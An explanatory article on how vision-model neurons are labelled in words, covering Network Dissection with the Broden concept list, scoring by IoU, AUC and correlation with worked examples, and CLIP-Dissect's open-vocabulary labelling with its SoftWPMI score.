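# How vision-model neurons are described in words: fixed labels, open vocabularies, logical formulas and free-form text

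## What a neuron description is and how it is scored

A neuron description is a word, a formula or a sentence that states which images make one unit of a vision model respond. A vision model is a neural network that takes images as input, usually to classify them or match them with captions. Training sets the numbers inside the network, but nobody assigns roles to its units, and a large model has tens of thousands of them. Some units still respond to things that people have names for, such as lamps, wheels or snow. For years researchers found these units by looking at pictures one unit at a time. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this by comparing each unit with a fixed list of annotated concepts. Later methods have widened the list, joined its entries into formulas or replaced it with free text.

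### Neurons and activation maps

In a convolutional network, a neuron is one channel of a layer, a small learned filter that the network applies at every position of the image. The filter returns one number per position, and the grid of these numbers is the neuron's activation map for that image. A high value means that the pattern the filter responds to is present around that position. The grid is usually coarser than the image, so methods that compare the two first enlarge the grid to the image's size.

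*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies a version of VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Neuron 150 of the 512 in its last convolutional layer responds to airplanes, although the training data had only scene labels, such as "airfield" and "hangar", and no airplane label. The researchers classified a photograph as showing an airplane if the highest value on this neuron's map exceeded 23.4. This test separated airplane photographs from photographs of other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on everything else). The photographs came from ImageNet, which the network had not been trained on.

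A vision transformer instead starts by cutting the image into square patches. For an image of H by W pixels and patches P pixels wide, *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) gives the number of patches as HW/P², so a 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches yields 196. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token and adds one more, the class token, from which it computes its output at the end. Attention blocks then move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. The neurons that people describe are in the MLPs. Each has one activation per token (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*). The activations for the patches, arranged in patch order, also form an activation map. The class token's activation is not part of the map because that token doesn't correspond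 to any place in the image.

A transformer's map needs more caution than a convolutional network's because attention has already mixed information across patches. A high value at one patch need not mean that the relevant object is there. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in OpenCLIP, a widely used open model. At layer 6, fewer than ten neurons respond very strongly at a few patches, mostly of plain background. These patches have lost their local content and hold information about the whole image. In DINOv2, another transformer, a simple classifier given only such a patch's token reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet classes, against 73.3% for a patch from the middle of the picture. Someone who described these neurons from their maps alone would write "blank wall" or "sky", although the neurons have nothing to do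 with walls or sky. When Jiang and colleagues set neurons of this kind to zero, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%, so they do matter to the model.

Many methods reduce the activation map to one number per image. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, take the average over all positions; others take the maximum. A neuron that reaches 25 on four cells out of a hundred and stays at 0 elsewhere has the same average as a neuron that sits at 1 everywhere, though only the first pattern indicates a small object. The maximum distinguishes the two, but a single stray cell can determine it. Using one number per image also makes these methods more general, because anything that turns an image into a number can take the neuron's place, as Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) note in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. One example is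 a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active parts.

### The probing dataset and the top-activating images

To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers run a collection of images, called the probing dataset, through the model and record the neuron's activation on each image. Most papers print about five of the neuron's top-activating images, those with the highest activations, next to its label.

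A label describes a neuron on a particular population of images and may fail on another, so the choice of collection matters. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) labelled 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice with the same method, once on images from the ADE20k dataset and once on images from Pascal. For 60 of the neurons, the two labels were very different. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool-table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal. The label from the other dataset usually scored below the method's threshold for a match, which suggests that these neurons do not generally respond to both concepts. The labels probably differ partly because the datasets differ in content, with dogs in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

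*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the top-activating images show only the extreme end of a neuron's activations. If the five strongest images all show spaniels, the next five hundred may show other dogs, cats or brown carpets. Researchers still rely on the top images because most neurons are inactive most of the time, so a random sample contains little to describe. In 2023, a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe neurons of a language model, according to the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). The team ran 50,000 texts through the model and showed GPT-4 the top 20 for each neuron, since strongly activating texts gave better descriptions than random ones.

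A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Gandelsman and colleagues found many in CLIP when they broke down each neuron's effect on the model's output into words; one neuron was associated with both ships and cars. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) write that such a neuron is commonly modeled as an OR of concepts. Under this model, a description that names only one of the concepts is too narrow, but it can still look perfect if the images that activate the neuron most all show that concept. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) addresses this by cropping each strongly activating image to the region where the neuron's activation map is highest, sorting the crops into clusters and describing each cluster separately.

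### Candidates, a judge and a score

Description methods look very different from one another, but nearly all of them have the same three parts. There is a source of candidate descriptions. There is a judge, which decides whether a given candidate fits a given image. And there is a score, which compares the judge's verdicts with the neuron's activations over the probing dataset. Yan and colleagues write this compactly. The neuron is a function f from an image to a number, and a concept is a function c from an image to a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the concept is present. With C as the set of candidates and sim as the score, the method returns

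ĉ = arg max sim(f, c), taken over all c in C.

Network Dissection takes its candidate descriptions from an annotated dataset and scores them against human annotations of where each concept appears. The probing images must therefore be labeled for every candidate. Oikarinen and Weng removed this constraint by scoring candidates with a pretrained model. By default, their candidates are the 20,000 most common English words, and the probing images need no labels. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies nearly the same method to the neurons of vision transformers. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) searches all English strings instead of a fixed list and scores them with a model of how people describe sets of images.

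A method can also have a model generate images that fit the candidate description, rather than check existing images, and measure how strongly they activate the neuron. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) scores each candidate by how high its generated images rank among the neuron's activations, and *LINE* (2026) includes a score based on their mean activation. If the method compares these images with ordinary photographs, it treats the photographs as lacking the concept. Nobody has checked the photographs for it, and some will contain it, as Oikarinen and colleagues observe.

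The errors of any kind of judge carry over into the description. If the judge misses dogs seen from behind, a neuron that responds to every dog will look like a mediocre match for "dog", and another word may score higher.

Pretrained models now supply the candidates or do the judging. One kind, the image-text matching model, scores how well a text fits an image. CLIP, the best known, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that an image and its caption become similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image and text vectors. SigLIP is a later model of the same type, and some methods use it to estimate the probability that a concept is in an image.

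A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so it can propose descriptions in whole sentences. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o received images altered to show where a neuron was active and produced descriptions such as "concept related to lamps".

A text-to-image model generates images from a written prompt. Kopf and colleagues tested whether four image classifiers respond to images from Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade as they do to photographs. The neuron for a class responded slightly more to generated images of that class than to real ones, but the two sets of responses overlapped substantially. Stronger models than GPT-4o and Stable Diffusion XL now exist, so a result obtained with either may understate what the same method would achieve today.

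### Three scores on six images

Suppose that a neuron gives the activations below on six images and that the candidate is "dog".

| Image | Activation | Dog in the image | Activation above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 8 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 7 | no | yes |
| 4 | 2 | yes | no |
| 5 | 1 | no | no |
| 6 | 0 | no | no |

Intersection over union (IoU) needs a threshold, here 5, to classify each activation as on or off. It is the number of cases where the neuron is on and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Both are true in images 1 and 2, and at least one is true in images 1 to 4, so the IoU is 2/4 = 0.50. Network Dissection counts pixels rather than images, comparing the stretched activation map with the annotated outline of the object, which is a much harder test. Bau and colleagues measured an IoU of only 9.0% for the airplane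 neuron of VGG-16, although it sorts whole photographs very well.

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. Three dog images and three others make nine pairs. The dog image has the higher activation in all of them except image 4 against image 3, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A neuron unrelated to the concept would score about 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues call this quantity "inverse AUC" and use "AUC" for a version in which neuron and concept swap roles.

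The correlation score is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, over many images, between the neuron's activations and the activations that someone or something predicts from the description. In the OpenAI study a second copy of GPT-4 made the predictions; in vision the judge's output usually serves. With 1 for "dog" and 0 for "no dog", the six images give

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²) = 5.5 / √(77.5 × 1.5) ≈ 0.51,

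where aᵢ is the activation on image i, cᵢ is the prediction, and the bars mark averages.

These are three different numbers for one neuron and one word, and small changes to the example move them in different ways.

| Change to the example | IoU | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Threshold of 1.5 instead of 5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Image 1 has activation 90 instead of 9 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
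| 94 more images, no dog, activation 0 | 0.50 | 0.997 | 0.77 |
| Candidate "spaniel", true of image 1 only | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Candidate "pet", true of images 1 to 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

IoU depends only on whether each activation is above or below a threshold, which someone has to choose. It also leaves out images where the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent, so the 94 empty images don't affect it.

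AUC needs no threshold, but it depends only on the order of the activations. Adding easy negatives pushes AUC towards 1 even though image 3, which contains no dog, still activates the neuron strongly. AUC also gives "spaniel" and "pet" the same perfect score, although "spaniel" misses two of the three images that strongly activate the neuron.

Correlation takes the relative sizes of the activations into account but ignores their scale and baseline, so doubling every activation or adding 10 to each changes nothing. A single image with an extreme activation can shift it substantially. Adding the empty images also raised it from 0.51 to 0.77, so correlation scores from different probing datasets are not directly comparable. Oikarinen and colleagues tested eighteen such measures, and IoU and correlation passed but this form of AUC did not.

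None of the three measures how the neuron affects the model's output. Two neurons with identical activations would get identical scores even if one pushed the model towards "dog" and the other pushed it away.

### Expressiveness and reliability

In the example, "pet" beats "dog" on every score, but a method can return "pet" only if the word is among its candidates. A method's expressiveness is the range of statements it can produce. If that range is too small, the method picks the least bad candidate or reports no match. Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a neuron gets a low score if it matches an understandable concept that is missing from their dataset.

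Reliability is the separate question of whether the description is true of the neuron. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that actually responds to hospital-specific markings. The label is fluent, specific and medically sensible, but a doctor who relied on it could choose the wrong treatment. They divide reliability into faithfulness, which is whether the concept captures what the neuron responds to, and stability, which is whether another probing dataset would give the same concept.

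A larger vocabulary gives more chances of a lucky match, but this makes scores only slightly less reliable. Yan and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a score on the probing dataset and its true value over the population from which the images come. For plain accuracy, the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, their formula implies that with 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the scores of 1,000 candidates are all within 0.023 of their true values. With 20,000 candidates, the margin grows to 0.026.

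The bound does not account for the more serious problems. It assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct, but a judge that must rule on 20,000 words without annotations will be wrong about some of them. It also assumes a finite set of candidates and images drawn at random from the relevant population. A language model that composes its own sentences has no finite set of candidates, and the neurons whose descriptions changed from "pool-table" to "horse" show how much a description can depend on the images.

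## Matching neurons to a fixed list of annotated concepts

Network Dissection treats each neuron as if it outlined one kind of thing in photographs, and labels it with the concept whose human annotations best match those outlines. This requires only one pass of the probing images through the network, with no training or language model.

### Broden, the list of concepts

Bau and colleagues made the list in 2017 by merging five existing image collections into one, called Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"). According to their conference slides, Broden has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts of six kinds.

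| Kind of concept | Number of concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part of an object | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Color | 11 | 59,250 |

The rows add up to 1,376 rather than 1,197. Bau and colleagues don't explain the difference, but some words may be counted under more than one kind.

Broden's scene and texture labels apply to whole images. Its other labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. If an annotator outlined the "left front cat leg" of a black cat, Broden labels those pixels "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden omits position words such as "left", combines synonyms, and leaves out every concept with fewer than ten images. People annotated everything except the colors, which a program assigned.

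### From an activation map to a label

Network Dissection first sets a threshold for each neuron, the activation value that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, where each map has 14 by 14 positions, about one position per image exceeds the threshold on average, though these positions cluster in the images that contain whatever the neuron responds to. Because each neuron has its own threshold, neurons with large and small activations can be compared.

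The method then enlarges the activation map to the size of the annotations by interpolating between neighboring positions. Pixels at or above the threshold count as "on". This gives a mask Mₖ(x) for neuron k on image x, which the method compares with L_c(x), the pixels that have the label c:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The bars mean "number of pixels", and both sums run over the whole dataset before the division. The sums skip images that have no labels of the relevant kind. If nobody annotated a photograph for textures, for example, a missing texture label doesn't mean the texture is absent. Here is an invented example with three images and the concept "lamp".

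| Image | Neuron on | Lamp | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 800 | 400 | 1,000 |
| B | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| C | 0 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Total | 900 | 1,500 | 400 | 2,000 |

The IoU is 400/2,000 = 0.20. The neuron's score is lowered by responding where there is no lamp in image B and by missing a lamp in image C. Averaging the three images' IoUs would give 0.13. Summing first gives large objects more weight than small ones.

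The method repeats this for every concept and keeps the one with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector of the concept; otherwise, it counts as uninterpretable. Bau and colleagues chose the cutoff by hand. They report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than the count for any one network.

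A cutoff of 0.04 is low. If a neuron is active on 100,000 pixels and the concept also covers 100,000, an overlap of about 7,700 pixels is enough to reach it, even though more than 92% of the neuron's active area lies outside the concept. A low cutoff is partly justified, because a coarse activation map can't follow the outline of a chair leg even if the neuron responds only to chair legs. But a score just above the cutoff is weak evidence that the label fits the neuron, so the score should always appear next to the label.

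The concept's size also limits the IoU. If a neuron is active in 0.5% of the area and walls fill 20% of it, the IoU for "wall" can't exceed 0.005/0.20 = 0.025, even if every active pixel lies on a wall. A neuron that responded only to walls would therefore fail the cutoff for "wall" and might be labeled as a smaller object that often hangs on walls.

### Checking the labels against people

A major advantage of this method is that anyone can check its labels. If a neuron gets the label "lamp" with an IoU of 0.12, a skeptic can open the images and recount the active pixels inside the lamp outlines. Except for color labels, the score doesn't depend on another model's output. Few later methods can be checked this way, because most rely on a pretrained model to identify what is in an image.

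Bau and colleagues also asked crowd workers whether the labels made sense. They used a version of AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, that they had trained to classify scenes. For each neuron, workers saw 15 images with its most active regions highlighted and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered only neurons for which people had already agreed on a description. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) break the results down further in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*.

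| Layer | Neurons people could describe | Of these, color or texture | Of these, objects | Network Dissection labels accepted | Human-written labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 109 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 127 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 114 | 71% | 91% |

Early layers respond mostly to colors and textures, and later layers increasingly to objects. The labels are also best in the last layer, where workers accepted 71% of them, compared with 91% of labels written by people. Even in that layer, workers accepted only 39% of texture labels. Because the workers saw only the most active regions, a label they accepted could still be wrong about the neuron's weaker responses.

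### Detectors in different networks

Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, counted the object detectors in the last convolutional layer of two architectures. They compared versions trained on ImageNet, which has object labels, with versions trained on Places, which has only scene labels.

| Network | Training images | Object detectors | Different objects among them |
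|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

In both architectures, training on scenes produced detectors for more kinds of object than training on objects did. Bau and colleagues suggest this is because a scene consists of many objects, so recognizing objects helps recognize scenes. Many detectors were duplicates, and the most common label in the networks trained on ImageNet was "dog", which fits a training set with many dog breeds.

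Zhou and colleagues rank networks by how many different concepts their neurons match. ResNet comes first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They concede that this count may favor large networks. ResNet's last layer has eight times as many neurons as AlexNet's, which accounts for much of its lead, and VGG comes first when they divide the count by the number of neurons.

The training task also affects which kinds of detectors a network develops. Networks trained without human labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to color black-and-white photographs had almost no color detectors, because its input had no color.

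### Rotating the representation

All of this assumes that single neurons are the right things to label. At each position of the image, a layer with 256 neurons produces a list of 256 numbers, and one could equally label mixtures of those numbers. Before 2017, researchers usually assumed that random mixtures would be as easy to interpret as single neurons, in which case a neuron's label would reveal nothing special about that neuron.

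Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The rotation replaces each neuron's output with a weighted mixture of all 256 outputs. It loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. Yet the number of concepts on the list that had a matching neuron fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues then found that rotation barely changed accuracy. When they retrained the later layers on top of a rotated layer, the network reached 51.7%, against 51.9% without the rotation.

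This is good evidence that training aligns some concepts with single neurons. It does not show that neurons are the best units to describe, because a method that searches for good directions could do better than both neurons and random mixtures. The remaining 20% shows that even random mixtures pass the 0.04 cutoff for some concepts, which is another reason to be cautious about labels that barely pass. For some mixtures, such as one that seemed to detect heads, the top-activating images looked highly consistent, but the IoU over the whole dataset was lower.

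### The 2020 version: a model draws the outlines

Hand-drawn outlines take a lot of work to make, and they limit the method to annotated images. In 2020, Bau and colleagues replaced them with the output of a segmentation model, a network trained to mark which pixels belong to which concept. This let them probe a scene classifier with new, unannotated photographs from its own domain. They also raised the share of positions that count as active from 0.5% to 1%, but kept the rest of the scoring much the same.

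The list grew to 1,825 concepts but is still fixed, because the segmentation model can detect only the concepts in its training data. The model detects 335 classes of object, fewer than Broden's 584. Most of the growth came from mechanically splitting each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, which added four parts for every class. Segmentation models that accept any word came later, in methods that build formulas from detected concepts.

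The segmentation model used as the new reference makes mistakes. Its average IoU is 54.2% for materials, but only 28.8% for parts and 23.4% for objects. When a neuron's activation and the model's segmentation put an object in different places, the neuron's location may be the correct one. The test of the airplane neuron on ImageNet therefore mattered because people, rather than the segmentation model, had labeled the images.

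With this version, Bau and colleagues found neurons for 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Two layers earlier, they found neurons for fewer object classes (28) but slightly more parts (25).

They also tested whether the labelled neurons matter to the network, which IoU doesn't measure. For the class "ski resort", they set neurons in the last convolutional layer to zero one at a time and measured how much less accurately the network told ski resorts from other scenes. The four neurons with the largest effect had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while removing the other 492 left it at 77.7%. The same pattern held on average across all 365 scene classes. Neurons that were important to many classes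 also tended to have higher IoU scores, meaning they matched their labels more closely.

### Only the strongest activations count

Both versions discard at least 99% of a neuron's activations before making any comparison. When Zhou and colleagues loosened the threshold to keep up to 4% of positions, more neurons received general labels such as colors and textures. Two neurons labeled "painting" and "horse" at the strict threshold both matched "brown" best at a loose one.

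Zhou and colleagues think the strict threshold is the one that shows what the neuron is specifically sensitive to. That is a fair reason to prefer it, but "horse" then describes only the neuron's peak activity, and "something brown" is the better description over most of its range. The concept's size contributes to the effect, since a larger active area overlaps better with a label that covers many pixels.

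*Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) makes a related criticism of the term "object detector". A good detector should respond to most images of the object and to few others. The study found that neurons in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work had described as object detectors missed many images of their object and responded to many images without it. It also found that precision, the share of strongly activating images that show the object, overstates selectivity. The airplane neuron performed much better, but it was an example its discoverers chose to present. For an ordinary neuron, "responds most strongly to airplanes" is a safer claim than "detects airplanes".

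### One label for several concepts

When a neuron passes the cutoff for more than one concept, Network Dissection reports only the highest-scoring one. Neuron 759 in one layer of GoogLeNet responds to both jets and white ellipsoids, but Bau and colleagues list it on the project page only as an airplane neuron, with an IoU of 0.144.

The problem isn't visible in the score either. If a neuron covered all horses and all dogs and nothing else, and the two filled equal areas, its IoU would be 0.50 for each. The method would report one of them, and the neuron would look like a good but imprecise detector of that animal. Formulas such as "horse OR dog" over the same annotations can express this case.

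### The label depends on the images

Broden's mixture of datasets also affects which concept a neuron is matched to. Ramaswamy and colleagues got very different labels for many of the same neurons when they used ADE20k and Pascal, which are both part of Broden. The appendix of their study reports that 69 of 123 labels were very different, while the main text reports 60.

Seven of the neurons had the label "pool table" on ADE20k. On Pascal, the same seven had the labels "airplane", "ceiling", "horse", "food", "bird", "motorbike" and "tv monitor". "Pool table" probably stands in for various shapes or textures that pool tables share and for which ADE20k has no better label, since the network is unlikely to have seven neurons for pool tables.

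Neuron 257 barely passed as "tent" on ADE20k, with an IoU of 0.042, but scored 0.279 as "bus" on Pascal, one of the highest scores in the study. ADE20k does have a label for buses, "autobus", which two other neurons received. A neuron can miss a suitable label on the list if the dataset's images don't bring out its response to that concept.

Polysemantic neurons account for few of these changes, since only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the cutoff for both labels. The datasets also differ in how often they contain a concept and how they show it. Bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room.

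The researchers recommend probing images that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they propose retraining the classifier's final layer on the probing images to reproduce the original classifier's predictions, then checking how often it succeeds. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20k is the better choice for this network, though still flawed. The neuron experiment covered only one network, so the share of unstable labels could differ considerably in others. The 2020 version reduces the problem by drawing its probing images from the same source as the training images.

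### Concepts that are not on the list

If the list lacks the right concept, no choice of images or threshold will produce it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to the corner of a room, for which Broden has no entry. A neuron can also be too specific for the list. If a neuron responds only to the legs of wooden stools, its activations cover a small part of the pixels labelled "chair" and it may fall below the cutoff, although a person could describe it easily.

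Sometimes the list instead supplies a label that is close but inexact. In the fourth layer of AlexNet, people described one neuron as responding to windows, while Network Dissection labelled it "chequered", a texture. People described another neuron as responding to horizontal lines, and the method labelled it "crosswalk". In each case, both descriptions fit the pixels to some degree, but they suggest different ideas of what the network has learned.

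Adding a concept to the list is slow. For Broden, someone has to annotate it in at least ten images, and the 2020 version needs a segmentation model that has learned it. The researcher also has to think of the concept beforehand, which is hardest when a neuron responds to something nobody expected.

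## Choosing words from a large vocabulary with an image-text matching model

CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) takes a network, any collection of images and any list of words, and the images and words can be chosen independently. Users can add a concept just by adding a line to a text file, because CLIP, rather than human annotators, matches images to concepts.

### From images and words to a label

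The method takes the inner product of CLIP's vector for each probing image and its vector for each word on the list, and stores the results in a matrix P with one row per image and one column per word. The column for "lamp" contains a score for how well "lamp" fits each image.

The network under study processes the same images, and the averages of a neuron's activation maps, one per image, form a list q. The method compares q with every column of P and returns the word whose column matches best.

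The matrix is large, with a billion entries for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 20,000 words. But it doesn't depend on the network, so the same matrix can be used for every neuron of every network.

The choice of word then depends on how the method compares q with each column. The cosine of the angle between them works badly. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron. They tried three alternatives and chose one that uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most.

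### The scoring function

The function is called soft weighted pointwise mutual information, or SoftWPMI. It compares how well a word fits the neuron's images with how well the word fits images in general. For a word t and neuron k,

score(t, k) = Σₓ log(1 + p(x ∈ Bₖ) · (p(t | x) − 1)) − λ log p(t).

Bₖ is the set of images that show what neuron k responds to. The set's exact boundary is unknown, so the method gives each image x a probability p(x ∈ Bₖ) of belonging to it. This "soft" membership depends only on the image's rank by activation. It is 0.998 for the top-activating image, falls evenly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others.

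The term p(t | x) is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word t for image x. The method computes it by multiplying the image's row of P by 10 and applying a softmax, which turns the numbers into positive ones that add up to 1. Adding "puppy" to the list therefore lowers the probability of "dog".

An image outside Bₖ contributes log 1 = 0 to the sum. An image that certainly belonged to Bₖ would contribute log p(t | x), so a single image on which CLIP missed the concept could give the right word a very low score. Soft membership prevents this, because the expression inside the logarithm can't fall below 1 − p(x ∈ Bₖ). That floor is 0.002 for the first image and 0.03 for the hundredth. With 20,000 words, p(t | x) is usually tiny, and a small increase in it then raises the sum about 15 times as much for the first image as for the hundredth.

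The last term penalizes common words, meaning words that fit many neurons in the layer, regardless of how often people use them in English. To estimate p(t), the method calculates how well the word fits each neuron's top images and averages the results across the layer. A word such as "outdoors" fits many photographs, so without the penalty it could be chosen for neurons that have little in common. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Oikarinen and Weng use λ = 1.

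If a hundred neurons in a layer respond to dogs, the penalty lowers the score of "dog" for all of them, and the name of a breed may score highest even though the neurons respond to every dog. A word that fits a neuron poorly can also score highest if it fits the other neurons even worse. The score therefore measures how well a word distinguishes a neuron from others in the layer, rather than how well it covers what the neuron responds to. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* also uses mutual information, but estimates it with two trained models instead of CLIP.

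### Three images and two words

This example uses an invented layer with two neurons and a list containing only "dog" and "grass". The membership values are lower than the real ones to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Image | CLIP score, "dog" | CLIP score, "grass" | p("dog") | p("grass") | Membership, neuron 1 | Membership, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0 |
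| Dog in a meadow | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Empty lawn | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.9 |

Neuron 1 responds to the two dog pictures, but CLIP scores "grass" higher than "dog" for both. For "dog", the first image gives 1 + 0.9 × (0.40 − 1) = 0.46 and the second gives 1 + 0.8 × (0.40 − 1) = 0.52. Their product is 0.24. The same calculation gives the other values.

| | "dog" | "grass" |
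|---|---|---|
| Fit to neuron 1 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Fit to neuron 2 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Average fit, p(t) | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Score for neuron 1 | **0.11** | −0.44 |
| Score for neuron 2 | −0.12 | **0.30** |

Each score is the logarithm of the ratio between the word's fit to the neuron and its average fit across the layer's neurons. Both neurons would get the label "grass" if only fit counted. Dividing by the average penalizes "grass" because it fits neuron 2 even better, so neuron 1 gets the label "dog". If the layer had contained only neuron 1, both words would have scored 0 and the method could not have chosen between them.

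### Accuracy on neurons with a known answer

Nobody knows the right label for most neurons. The last layer of a classifier is an exception, because it has one neuron per class and each neuron is trained to respond to its class. Oikarinen and Weng tested their method on this layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used the 1,000 class names as the possible labels and counted a label as correct only if it was the name of the neuron's own class.

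| Comparison function | CIFAR-100 images | Broden images | ImageNet validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% |
| Order of the images | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% |
| Mutual information, fixed set of top images | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% |

SoftWPMI did best on all three collections. The choice of probing images mattered almost as much as the choice of function, and accuracy fell by half when the images came from CIFAR-100, a collection of very small images in 100 classes.

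Although CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, the method used its images to name the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It recognized a neuron for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. CLIP's scores evidently reflect faint resemblances that the method can use. Network Dissection can't do this, because a concept that appears in no image has an IoU of 0. But a person can't check the label "little blue heron" by looking at pictures of dolphins.

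The word list also had a large effect. When a list lacked the exact class names, the researchers measured how close each label was in meaning to the class name. They used a language model to turn both into vectors and took the cosine between them, which is 1 for identical text. All results in this table use the ImageNet validation images.

| Word list | Average similarity to the class name |
|---|---|
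| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common English words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common English words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| The 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

Larger vocabularies helped, but Broden's 1,197 concepts did as well as 3,000 common words. A list of exactly the right names did far better than any other list. With the 20,000-word vocabulary, replacing the ImageNet images with Broden's lowered the similarity from 0.53 to 0.39. Adding Broden's images to ImageNet's made almost no difference.

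A comparison of CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection used a ResNet-18 that sorts scenes into 365 classes, 267 of which share a name with a concept in Broden. Both methods used Broden's images and concepts, but only Network Dissection used human annotations. CLIP-Dissect found the right name for 58.1% of the output neurons for those 267 classes, against 43.8% for Network Dissection.

CLIP-Dissect is also fast. On a single Tesla P100, a graphics processor that was already old in 2022, it labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in 3 minutes and 50 seconds, while Network Dissection needed more than four hours. Once CLIP has processed the images and words, labelling each further neuron takes only some arithmetic on the matrix.

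However, the accuracy figures come from the last layer, which is an unusually easy case. Each neuron there has one correct name that no other neuron shares, and the penalty for common words works best under that condition. In a hidden layer, several neurons may respond to the same thing, and others don't respond to anything that has a name.

### A replaceable list is still a list

An open vocabulary is one that the user can replace or extend, but the answer is still one of its entries. By default, CLIP-Dissect uses a vocabulary of single English words, so it can't return "little blue heron" unless the user adds that phrase. It also returns the best-scoring entry even if every entry is wrong.

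A cutoff on the score filters out some bad labels. Oikarinen and Weng propose a cutoff of 0.16, which was met by 77.8% of the neurons they examined in ResNet-50 and 69.7% of those in ResNet-18. They chose this value so that people's ratings of the labels above it would average 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Labels below it still averaged 0.53, so the cutoff only roughly separates good labels from bad ones.

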